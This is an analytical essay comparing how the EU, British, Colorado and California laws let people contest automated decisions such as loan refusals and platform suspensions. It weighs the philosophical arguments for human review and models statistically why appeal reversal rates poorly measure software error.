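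Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contract or consent. The worker can also ask the platform to review the decision, even though a human took it.

Under the DSA, platforms can let software make the first decision, unless the GDPR prevents it. Users have six months to complain free of charge. The British and Colorado laws also provide for review on request, but Colorado requires it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August would require the company to prove that a review was unreasonable, based on factors including the harm, the cost and the company's size. The rules would presume that review was reasonable if the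 decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, but not if it denied them a car loan.

The AI Act splits the two functions differently. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an output without enough independent checking), override the output and stop the system. People affected by a decision cannot trigger this oversight. Under Article 86, they can request only a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The nurse would still need Article 22 to get the outcome changed. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties that the amendment postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on it before those duties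 apply.

### Who reviews and by what standard

Of the six laws, only the DSA provides for an outside body to review individual decisions. The platform reviews the decision first, "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, so software can still do much of the work. A user who is still dissatisfied can choose any dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pay the fees if it loses. But the body's decision is not binding, so a platform that loses can still refuse to restore the post. The user can also go to court.

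Article 20 of the DSA is clearer than Article 22 of the GDPR about when a complaint should succeed. The platform must reverse a removal if the complaint shows that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, and it must lift a suspension if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant one. This works well when the platform has misapplied a rule, but it gives less help to someone whose post did break the terms and who thinks the terms should have made an exception.

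In Colorado, the reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and may not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and the main factors behind it. The draft rules from August would also require, where feasible, a reviewer who is neither the person who made the original decision nor one of that person's subordinates. Senior managers could not steer the outcome, and no automated decision system could assist. The company would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to suspend the adverse decision in the meantime if possible.

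Colorado's law also lets people correct factual mistakes in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The nurse could have a default by someone with the same name removed from her file, but she could not demand that the lender change her score of 0.84. To challenge the score, she would have to ask for a review, where she could present her foreign record.

The Platform Work Directive is less exact about the reviewer. The platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision, but Article 11 does not require this to be someone other than the person who made it. The deadlines are also poorly matched, because the platform has two weeks from receiving a request for review to answer it, but two weeks from making the decision to correct an infringement. If a courier requests a review ten days after the decision, the platform has until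 day 24 to answer her but only until day 14 to correct the infringement.

### The duty to prevent a repeat

Under Article 11(3) of the European Union's directive, if a decision that software made or supported infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. Whether it corrects the decision or pays compensation, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate, the modification of the automated decision-making system" or its withdrawal.

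Suppose a courier delivers a meal to a hospital basement, where her phone loses its signal. The platform's software records that she never arrived, so the platform withholds her €7 payment. She asks for a review and proves that she made the delivery. If Article 22 applied to a sum this small, the platform could comply by paying her and leaving the software unchanged. The directive would also require it to take steps to prevent the same error in future, for example by accepting a code from the customer as proof of delivery.

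The words "if appropriate" mean that the platform does not always have to change its software. It could instead have an employee check every refusal in which the signal dropped out. But it would have to act, and if the refusals continued, it would struggle to show that it had taken the necessary steps. The text also refers to "such decisions" without limiting them to the worker who complained, so the natural reading is that the platform must protect other couriers too.

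The duty applies only if a decision infringes the courier's rights, and a decision can be wrong without doing so. Withholding pay that she has earned very probably infringes them. It is less clear whether offering her fewer deliveries does, if the software has misjudged how fast she cycles. If it does not, the platform owes her a reasoned reply but need not change anything. A platform could also pay her as a gesture of goodwill while denying that it had infringed her rights. The duty would remain if there had been an infringement, but a union or regulator would have to establish that later.

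Article 10 applies the same duty to problems that platforms discover themselves. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual automated decisions affect its workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions infringed workers' rights, it must take the necessary steps, including changing or withdrawing the system if appropriate. Such an evaluation could count every refusal that followed a lost signal, including those that couriers never challenged.

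Article 11 does not apply to people who also count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with traders, although Article 10 still protects them. The workers Article 11 does cover also depend on their own country's law, because a directive binds governments and a courier generally cannot enforce one directly against a private company. If her country has not written the directive into national law, she has to rely on the GDPR and whatever national protection already existed.

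### Laws that stop at the single case

The DSA contains duties to improve systems, but does not connect them to individual complaints. Suppose a platform's nudity filter removes a museum's photographs of statues. If the museum complains successfully, Article 20 requires the platform to restore the photographs, but not to change the filter. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions, as well as the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including those connected with content moderation, and reduce them. A platform of that size might therefore have to repair the filter if it restricted free expression widely enough, while a medium-sized platform could leave the filter unchanged and restore photographs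 after each successful complaint.

The AI Act makes the developer mostly responsible for fixing high-risk systems. A developer that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The developer must also monitor the system's performance after sale, partly with information from the organisations that use it. In principle, the nurse's lender could tell the developer that the model keeps refusing good borrowers who have lived abroad. But the Act does not specifically require the lender to report the decisions it reverses, and a model with this defect can still comply.

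Britain's Articles 22A to 22D impose no duty to change a system after a review. Article 22D allows ministers to add to the safeguards by regulation, so they might be able to introduce such a duty without a new act of Parliament. SB 947 doesn't require changes to the system either. If the human reviewer finds an output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss that employee, but can keep using the same software for everyone else.

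### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's statute has no such duty either, but the Colorado Attorney General's August draft comes closer to one. Under the draft, if the software may have malfunctioned, for instance through a glitch or a configuration error, the review "may include" correcting the software and making the decision again. If the software may have considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, or if the circumstances were atypical, the reviewer would probably look at the person's own evidence and decide whether it changes the outcome.

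The draft illustrates both with a landlord whose software advises against renewing a lease. In the first example, the tenant's record shows violations of her rental agreement but omits that investigators cleared her of some of them. Under the draft, the reviewer should consider her evidence, because examining the software would not be meaningful when it would still lack the missing information. In the second, the tenant has always paid on time and has no violations, and every entry in the record is correct. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and orders an audit. If the audit finds one, the landlord can correct the software and run the decision again. If the landlord can't effectively correct it, the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence afresh.

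The first example is a poor fit for system feedback. If the software has no field for the result of an investigation, it will treat every other cleared tenant the same way. The fault is systemic, but the draft treats it as a problem with one tenant's evidence. The draft would probably handle the nurse's case similarly. Her foreign record is important information that the model lacked, so a reviewer would read it and might approve her loan without changing the model. The draft reserves repairs for software that does not work as intended, and her lender intended to use only domestic records.

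The outcome could also depend heavily on how the nurse worded her request. In another of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because their credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer only needs to confirm that the software worked properly. If the nurse asked for another look without mentioning her foreign record, a reviewer could follow this example and uphold the refusal.

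These rules may change. The attorney general issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the draft kept the January start date even though final rules would not appear until shortly before it. The attorney general had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply, or else a grace period or staggered deadlines. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, proposes that companies give reasons specific to each decision and record at the time what the human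 reviewer considered.

### Records and enforcement

Records like these would also help show whether reviews lead to changes. The Colorado statute requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance. These may include software version numbers, change logs and notes on changes made to reduce harm. The August draft would add a written justification for the outcome of each review. With both kinds of record, an investigator could see whether a lender had changed its model after a series of similar reversals, and perhaps whether it did so because of them.

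Few people will be in a position to check whether companies comply. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general sole power to enforce these duties, and companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. In California, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

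Enforcement of the Platform Work Directive may prove much stronger. Data protection authorities supervise the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. Unions and other representatives can bring cases for workers, and courts can order platforms to disclose evidence. Platforms must also give workers' representatives the results of the evaluations required every two years and inform them before making substantial changes to their systems. A union could therefore learn that a platform had changed how it verifies deliveries, but the directive does not require the platform to disclose which complaints, if any, prompted the change.

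## The argument for judging the individual case

Article 22 leaves open whether a reviewer must do more than check that the lender applied its own rule correctly to accurate data. The argument for doing more starts from the limits of general rules. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every general rule has exceptions that its inputs cannot show.
2. Nobody should suffer serious harm merely for being such an exception.
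3. A human who hears from the person can weigh facts outside the inputs.
4. Serious automated decisions should therefore be open to human review.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that review does more good than harm overall, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption. The argument supports only a right to contest a machine's decision before a human. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes this right from a right to opt out of machine decisions and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether.

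### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle made this argument in the fourth century BC. His *Nicomachean Ethics* describes equity as "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". Laws have to be written in general terms, but human affairs vary too much for those terms to fit every case. When a case arises that the legislator did not foresee, it is right to fill the gap as the legislator would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle attributes the gap to the nature of human affairs, rather than to a fault in the law or the legislator. He compares an equitable decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

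The nurse's lender set its threshold at 0.90 to lend to people who would probably repay. If its managers had thought of an applicant with a spotless eight-year record abroad, they would probably have wanted to lend to her, so an exception would serve the purpose of the rule. A reviewer could not use the same test to approve an applicant with no good record anywhere. Aristotle also calls people equitable if they accept less than the law would give them. A lender that knowingly took a bad risk out of sympathy might be equitable in this sense, but nobody has a right to such generosity.

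Unlike Aristotle's law, which gives the wrong answer in the unforeseen case, the scoring model's estimate of 0.84 is correct for people with the same inputs as the nurse. The reviewer would add information that the estimate leaves out.

### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a legal right based on a similar idea. It begins with the technical reasons why models have exceptions. The training data may contain too few people of a certain kind. The model may be too simple for the pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve. Developers may have trained it on one population while the lender uses it on another. The inputs may also leave out facts that matter, as in the nurse's case.

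People generalise too, but Cen and Raghavan think software deserves special attention because of its scale. If one recruiter dislikes a CV, the next may like it, but a hiring algorithm that many employers use can reject the same person at all of them. Likewise, the nurse gains little by applying to another lender if that lender buys its scores from the same agency.

A lender with an accurate model normally presumes that the model suits every applicant. Cen and Raghavan argue that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should instead presume that the person is an exception, and impose the harm only once it is confident enough that they are not. Trivial decisions would need only a cursory look at the individual case.

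How much confidence is enough depends on the harm, and the decision-maker must then consider the rule's individualization and uncertainty. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains. Some of it is epistemic, meaning that more information would reduce it, and some is aleatoric, meaning that no information available at the time could. Extra inputs don't always reduce even epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a medical model makes predictions from similar past patients, adding each patient's height and weight for every year of their life makes the description more precise but leaves hardly any past patients who match it. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will one day commit murder. No amount of detail at birth could justify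 this, because so much of what matters has yet to happen.

Someone who invokes the right does not have to prove that the rule was wrong about them, which is often impossible. A defendant denied bail, for example, can't show that they would have turned up for trial. Cen and Raghavan therefore look at whether the decision-maker had good enough grounds to apply the rule to this person. In their example, a rule that flips a coin would make some correct recommendations, but no court should sentence anyone based on them. A lender, on the other hand, can take proper care and still refuse someone who would have repaid, so a person cannot cancel a decision just by claiming to be an exception.

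The nurse is in much the same position as the defendant, because she cannot prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received. The harm to her is moderate, because she may need the car for night shifts but can probably borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The decision is poorly individualized because the model has no input for her best evidence, her foreign record. Much of the uncertainty is epistemic, and she can reduce it by supplying that record. The remaining uncertainty, such as whether she will fall ill, applies just as much to the people the lender accepts. On balance, the lender should read her foreign record before refusing her, but it need not approve the loan if the record is poor or impossible to verify.

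Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for disputes modelled on US employment discrimination law. The nurse would first have to show that the lender had neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The lender could answer that doing better would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately. She could then propose a workable alternative, and might point out that HSBC UK already accepts credit histories from selected countries.

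This would move part of the burden of proof to the decision-maker. Cen and Raghavan contrast it with the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court considered a risk score when sentencing him, although the scoring method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because he could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this placed an enormous burden on him. The court also relied on the tool's accuracy, but they argue that this is an average and therefore weak evidence of whether the tool suited his case.

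Their framework does not specify how to measure harm or how much certainty a given harm requires, so both are left to judgement. It applies to machines as well as to the people who use them, so a lender might comply by using software that detects thin credit files and requests more documents. The argument for human review therefore needs a further reason to prefer a human.

### Individual justice and fair burdens

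Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model works by comparison. If the lender added twenty more inputs, the nurse would belong to a smaller group, but her score would still depend on how other people in that group had behaved. A reviewer can ask why her file is empty and conclude that, in her case, the empty file is not evidence of whether she repays her debts.

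Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, and thinks it is difficult to accommodate all three in one system. An organisation may also apply human judgement unevenly, so that only some people get individual justice.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the claim to be "treated as an individual" as a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of law. On this view, the state may not impose extra burdens on one person because other people who resemble them have broken the law. Jorgensen doubts that the point is to tailor decisions to the person, since statistical tools can already do so very closely, and closer tailoring sometimes leaves the person worse off.

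Jorgensen derives three conditions for any fact that police or courts use to predict crime. People must have control over it, they must be able to know that it counts, and if using it imposes burdens they can't avoid, its use must bring greater benefits to those same people. Living in a high-crime neighbourhood fails the first condition. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be used to make explosives, is a better candidate for use in prediction.

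Human decisions can violate these conditions as easily as automated ones. Jorgensen's example is cash bail in the United States, which typically requires a deposit of $10,000 and so keeps poor defendants in jail before trial. This is unfair even if a judge considers every defendant personally, and the remedy is to change the rule. Jorgensen limits this account to criminal law, and it doesn't settle what a private lender owes the nurse. But it shows that a demand for individual treatment can lead to better rules for everyone, whereas Binns's version leads to a human judging one case at a time.

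### Testing the premises

The legal scholar Aziz Huq is the most systematic critic of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still describes his analysis as the most significant treatment of the possible justifications, despite later changes in AI. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) writes about American public authorities that use machine learning, but most of his objections also apply to private lenders.

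Some rules have no hidden exceptions. Huq points out that the law often fixes in advance which facts matter, as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour does, and new facts then make no difference. A benefit for people under 25 is similar. Someone aged 26 may be just as poor, but a legislature that drew the line deliberately would refuse them even if it knew all about their case, so Aristotle's test gives them no exception. A credit threshold is different because the lender uses it to predict repayment, and the foreign record bears on that prediction. The premise that every rule has hidden exceptions therefore fits predictions better than it fits fixed entitlements, although a reviewer can correct false data in either case.

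Huq also denies that a mistake about someone is enough to show they were wronged. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so they accept that they will convict some innocent people. For Huq, the question is whether the system was flawed. But courts also let convicted people appeal. They can accept that some mistakes are unavoidable and still correct one when the person affected brings good evidence of it. The premise about harm is weaker when little is at stake. Cen and Raghavan themselves note that the law lets landlords ban all pets, although many pets do no damage.

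Human reviewers also generalise. An underwriter who trusts the nurse's foreign record does so because people who have repaid before usually repay again. Huq adds that a machine can receive individual evidence and a human can rely on statistics. This is a serious problem for Binns's strict ideal, which hardly any loan decision could meet. But the premise about human reviewers requires only that they can use a relevant fact for which the model has no input, even if they need a generalisation to interpret it.

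It is less clear that only humans can do this. Cen and Raghavan (2022) wrote that most, if not all, data-driven rules have fixed inputs, and this is still true of an ordinary credit score. But language models can now read a foreign bank statement and a letter of explanation that no developer planned for, and a lender could use one to handle requests for review. Any reason to insist on a human probably has to do with moral judgement. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. This argument seems more persuasive for a prison sentence than for predicting whether the nurse will repay a car loan.

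Reviewers who make exceptions can also treat like cases differently. If two nurses return with the same record, one reviewer may approve the first loan and another refuse the second. Huq's main example is the US federal courts, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

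Cen and Raghavan draw the opposite lesson from the 1970s, when many states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes. Some juries refused to convict murderers because a conviction meant a death sentence, and in 1976 the Supreme Court required sentencing in such cases to take account of the individual offender. The rigid rules had moved discretion to the jury's verdict instead of removing it. A lender can limit inconsistency by recording why it made an exception and applying the same reason to later applicants. But granting the exception to everyone with a good foreign record in effect changes the rule.

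### Who asks, and how many mistakes result

Review on request favours people who know how to ask. Huq begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when somebody investigated. But people whom the software rightly refused will also appeal. Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors, and doubts that a reviewer can easily tell them from the Catherines. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

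His shorter essay in *Psyche*, "When a machine does you wrong, what should you do", applies this to the exam grades that British authorities estimated with data analysis in 2020. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, better-off families would still be the most likely to appeal, and nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high.

This is a strong objection to relying on requests alone. An organisation can help people to make requests, or have a human check the most serious decisions without waiting for a request, as the Platform Work Directive requires before a platform suspends a worker, though both cost money. But refusing to review Catherine Taylor's case would help people who never ask only if the money saved went to them.

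Huq's central objection is that review may increase the total number of mistakes. If so, it is "undue process", a term he takes from the legal scholar Adam Samaha. A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let w be the share of people asking for review whom the software wrongly refused. Let c be the share of these people whom the reviewer approves, and m the share of rightly refused people whom the reviewer approves by mistake. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

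wc > (1 − w)m

Suppose 100 people whom the software rejected ask for human review, and the software was wrong about 30 of them. If the reviewer approves 20 of those 30 but also 10 of the other 70, mistakes fall from 30 to 20. If the reviewer approves the same 20 but also 25 of the other 70, mistakes rise to 35.

Huq cites several studies in which professionals' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. His examples include probation officers who departed from a tool's output in their ordinary work, which is evidence about oversight. A reviewer who hears from the person affected has more information, but whether this improves accuracy enough is an empirical question.

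The calculation also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though wrongly refusing someone a home may be much worse than wrongly granting a small loan. But Huq is right that wrong approvals have victims too. A defendant whom a judge wrongly releases may commit a violent crime, and a benefit paid to the wrong person may leave less for someone in need. An early draft by Cen (2022), *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, allows decision-makers to consider such effects on others and the cost of looking at each case.

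### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" where machines are suitable. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common performance standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. He thinks that a model lacking a relevant input should be improved, and that correcting one case at a time may delay the improvement.

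In the Psyche essay, he proposes that auditors or an ombudsman enforce the right, because individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. He mentions a Michigan system that flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, about 85 per cent of them wrongly. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still wrong. Examining such a system as a whole makes more sense than waiting for about 34,000 people to appeal separately.

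Huq considers machines unsuitable for decisions where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and for decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do.

The nurse's case shows what Huq's proposed right could miss. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if 84 in 100 people with a score of 0.84 repay. The lender's model meets this standard but leaves out the most important fact about her. Huq's definition is broader, so the nurse could argue that a model without foreign records falls below industry practice. That argument might succeed if many lenders accepted such records. But if her lender sees one returning emigrant in ten years, an auditor would have little reason to object to the model, and she needs someone to look at her file. Huq could reply that every system makes some mistakes and that the lender would do more good by spending the money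 for her review on testing. That reply is convincing only where review and testing compete for the same money and staff.

### Dignity, voice and accuracy

Other arguments for human review often appear alongside this one. Cen and Raghavan connect their proposal with dignity, meaning recognition of and respect for what is particular about each person. They consider dignity too vague to apply on its own because lawyers have used it to support conflicting claims. Geddes (2022) makes a related argument about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*: predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

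Huq answers that human decisions can be humiliating. An official may rank a claimant hastily, dislike them, or discuss their failings in front of others, and some people may prefer an impersonal machine. This is a good reason not to force a human decision on everyone, but a weaker objection to review on request, because people who would find human review degrading need not ask for it.

According to the argument from voice, people have an interest in a hearing whether or not they win. Huq cites research associated with the social psychologist Tom Tyler that links the chance to speak to an official with greater compliance with the law afterwards. He notes that others have recently challenged this evidence. He suspects that the wish for a human listener is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations may not share. But he admits he has no complete answer to the claim that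 a state's legitimacy depends on personal participation.

A review can provide either voice or individual judgement without the other. A reviewer could listen to the nurse for half an hour and then apply the cut-off without weighing her record, or could read her record and approve the loan without speaking to her.

The argument from accuracy holds that review is worth having because it reduces mistakes. It is the argument most vulnerable to technical progress. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe how courts are using, testing or debating AI tools for bail, sentencing and parole in the hope of more consistency and less human error. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people already tend to prefer humans to machines that perform better, and that this preference is harmful.

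If machines made fewer errors than people, accuracy would no longer be a general reason to prefer human decisions. Software followed by a reviewer with new information could still make fewer mistakes than software alone. The argument from voice does not depend on error rates, so it would still hold as long as people care whether the listener is human. The argument from dignity would also hold, at least if recognition has to come from another person.

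The argument for judging the individual case would still partly hold. A lender that refuses 10,000 people and is wrong about only 1 per cent of them still turns away 100 who should have had a loan, and the low error rate doesn't help them. The premise about human reviewers would hold only while they could add something the software lacked. If software could weigh the nurse's foreign record and her explanation as well as an underwriter could, she would still have a claim to individual consideration, but this argument alone would not entitle her to a human reviewer.

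## What appeals can and cannot reveal about a system

An organisation that reviews decisions on request builds up a record of its mistakes. But its reversal rate depends on who appeals and how well the reviewers judge, as well as how often the software is wrong. Two systems with very different error rates can therefore have almost the same reversal rate.

### A model of who appeals

Let e be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong. Let a₁ be the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision, and a₀ the chance that someone appeals a right one. Reviewers reverse a share d of the wrong decisions they see and a share f of the right ones.

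As a share of all adverse decisions, appeals against wrong decisions come to e·a₁ and appeals against right decisions to (1 − e)·a₀. Dividing reversals by appeals gives the reversal rate R:

R = [e·a₁·d + (1 − e)·a₀·f] / [e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₀]

Review corrects a wrong decision only if the person appeals and the reviewer spots the mistake. The share of wrong decisions that review corrects is therefore a₁·d, where a₁ is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and d is the share of those appeals in which the reviewer spots the mistake.

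Suppose two lenders each refuse 10,000 applicants a year and have equally good reviewers, with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that are wrong (e) | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of appeal after a wrong refusal (a₁) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of appeal after a right refusal (a₀) | 5% | 5% |
| Appeals | 200 + 450 = 650 | 150 + 350 = 500 |
| Reversals | 160 + 45 = 205 | 120 + 35 = 155 |
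| Reversal rate (R) | 31.5% | 31% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 840 of 1,000 | 2,880 of 3,000 |

Lender B's software is wrong three times as often as Lender A's, yet Lender B has a slightly lower reversal rate and receives fewer appeals. Anyone comparing these figures would probably prefer Lender B. The lenders differ in who appeals. At Lender A, wrongly refused people are four times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones, perhaps because the refusal letters give useful reasons. At Lender B, people can't tell whether they have a good case.

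The odds that an appeal concerns a wrong decision are

[e / (1 − e)] × (a₁ / a₀)

which gives 0.44 for Lender A and 0.43 for Lender B. If we know how good the reviewers are, we can work out these odds from the reversal rate. But we can't separate the error rate from the ratio of the two appeal rates without looking at decisions that nobody appealed.

Appeal results alone can leave a very wide range of possible error rates. At Lender A, 200 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 450 were right, but nobody has examined the other 9,350 refusals. If all of those were right, the error rate across all 10,000 refusals would be 2 per cent, and if all of them were wrong, it would be 95.5 per cent.

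Changes in a lender's reversal rate over time are no easier to interpret. If Lender B wrote clearer letters and 10 per cent of wrongly refused people appealed instead of 5 per cent, its reversal rate would rise from 31 to 42 per cent, even though the software would be no worse and review would correct twice as many mistakes. If Lender A's reviewers became careless and caught only 40 per cent of the wrong refusals they saw, its reversal rate would fall to 19 per cent, which managers could mistake for an improvement in the software.

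The appeal rates are also averages. Lender A's 1,000 wrong refusals might be split evenly between returning emigrants and temporary agency workers. If 190 of the emigrants appeal but only 10 of the agency workers do, a₁ is still 20 per cent. A lender that ranked its faults by the number of appeals would repair the model for the emigrants and might never notice its errors about the agency workers.

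### Mistakes in someone's favour

People rarely appeal a decision that wrongly favours them. Reuben Binns warns that an organisation that relies on challenges will probably review only wrongful denials and overlook wrongful grants. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) discuss this warning in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, a working paper from the Brussels Privacy Hub research centre, and conclude that review on request is not the best option the GDPR offers for protecting human rights.

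How much this matters depends on what else the organisation can observe. A lender learns about many of its wrong approvals when borrowers default, but refused applicants cannot show that they would have repaid. Appeals therefore give the lender information it would otherwise lack. A benefit office, by contrast, may never find out that it has paid someone who did not qualify.

An organisation that adjusts its rule only in response to reversals will see evidence that the rule is too strict but none that it is too lenient. Suppose the nurse's lender lowered its threshold from 0.90 to 0.84 because reviewers kept approving people like her. The change would prevent some wrong refusals, but the lender would also approve many people with the same score and no foreign record, and no appeal would reveal the resulting mistakes.

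Some people affected by a decision have no right to appeal it. Eder (2024) points out in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that individual remedies on online platforms help only users, although what platforms remove or promote also harms non-users.

### What a reversal teaches

A reversal may rest on evidence the software never had, such as the nurse's foreign record. Counting her case as a software error would be misleading, though the case does suggest that the model lacks a useful input.

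Other reversals don't show whether the first decision was wrong. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and online platforms, issued more than 7,000 "default decisions" in users' favour because platforms had not supplied the evidence it requested. Some of the platforms' original decisions may have been right. These rulings are evidence that the platforms cooperated poorly, which is a matter for regulators, but they don't show how well the platforms moderate content.

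The reasons for reversals therefore matter more than their number. Suppose the nurse's lender reversed 90 refusals last year. In 40 cases an entry on file was false, in 25 the applicant supplied a foreign credit record, in 15 the reviewer showed goodwill, and in 10 the lender had lost the file. The developers can tell these cases apart only if reviewers record the reason for each reversal, not just "refusal reversed". The 25 foreign records would then point to a gap in the model, and the 40 false entries to a problem with the data supplier.

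Even one well-documented reversal can reveal a fault. Once the lender has read the nurse's explanation, its developers can confirm within minutes that the model has no input for foreign loans. They can then search past applications for other people with an empty file and a recent move from abroad to see how common such cases are.

Retraining the model on the reviewed cases, treating the reviewers' decisions as correct, would be a poor substitute for the search because those cases are unrepresentative. At Lender A, 31 per cent of the appealed refusals are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all refusals, so a model trained only on appeals would greatly overestimate how often refused applicants deserve a loan. It would also learn from the reviewers' mistakes, since 45 of the 205 reversals were unjustified.

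Statisticians can correct for unequal selection by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to enter the sample. At Lender A, each appeal against a wrong refusal would count 5 times and each appeal against a right one 20 times, which restores the true totals of 1,000 and 9,000. But the lender would need to know a₁ and a₀ to calculate these weights, and the appeal records don't contain them. If the members of some group never appeal, weighting can't correct for their absence.

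### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, the organisation draws cases by lot, so wrong and right decisions have the same chance of selection. In the model this makes a₁ equal to a₀, and the formula shrinks to

R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

which we can solve for the error rate:

e = (R − f) / (d − f)

Auditors as good as the reviewers above would find fault with about 17 per cent of Lender A's refusals and 31 per cent of Lender B's. The formula converts these figures to the true error rates of 10 and 30 per cent. A sample of 400 files from each lender would place Lender A's error rate between about 5 and 15 per cent and Lender B's between about 23 and 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Each lender's reviewers already read more files than that for appeals. The lenders would need to know d and f, which they could estimate by giving auditors some files whose right answers they already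 knew.

An audit can also include approvals, so it can find mistakes in people's favour. Lyons and colleagues recommend audits by outsiders to look for problems, such as discrimination, that may not be visible in any single case. They compare this with the role of Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate systemic problems in government decisions while other bodies handle individual reviews.

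But an audit could easily miss the nurse. If only one of the 10,000 refusals concerned a returning emigrant, a sample of 400 would have a 4 per cent chance of including her. Even if it did include her, auditors who read only the lender's file would see an accurate record and a correctly calculated score. They would have to contact her and ask whether the file left anything out. Appeals are better than audits at revealing rare facts that only the applicant knows, though audits are much better at measuring common faults.

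In the 1970s, long before machine learning became common, the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that to treat welfare claimants fairly, agencies must manage the quality of all their decisions as well as hold hearings for people who object. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay by Ho, Marcus and Ray in The Regulatory Review, describes how Mashaw's work led to an official recommendation in 1973 that federal agencies adopt statistical quality control. A 2021 recommendation repeated this advice and suggested several ways to choose cases for review, including random sampling, sampling from particular groups and reviewing every decision. Some agencies also use software, such as the Social Security Administration's tool that checks draft decisions for over 30 types of possible error before judges issue them.

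Quality checks do not always improve decisions, though. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on former soldiers' claims for benefits. Experienced lawyers checked a random selection of the Board's draft decisions and corrected legal errors. The stated aim was to reduce later appeals and the number of cases sent back by courts. The random selection allowed the researchers to compare checked and unchecked cases fairly. Across more than 500,000 cases, the checked ones fared no better. The researchers conclude that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress and other outside bodies with an appearance of accuracy.

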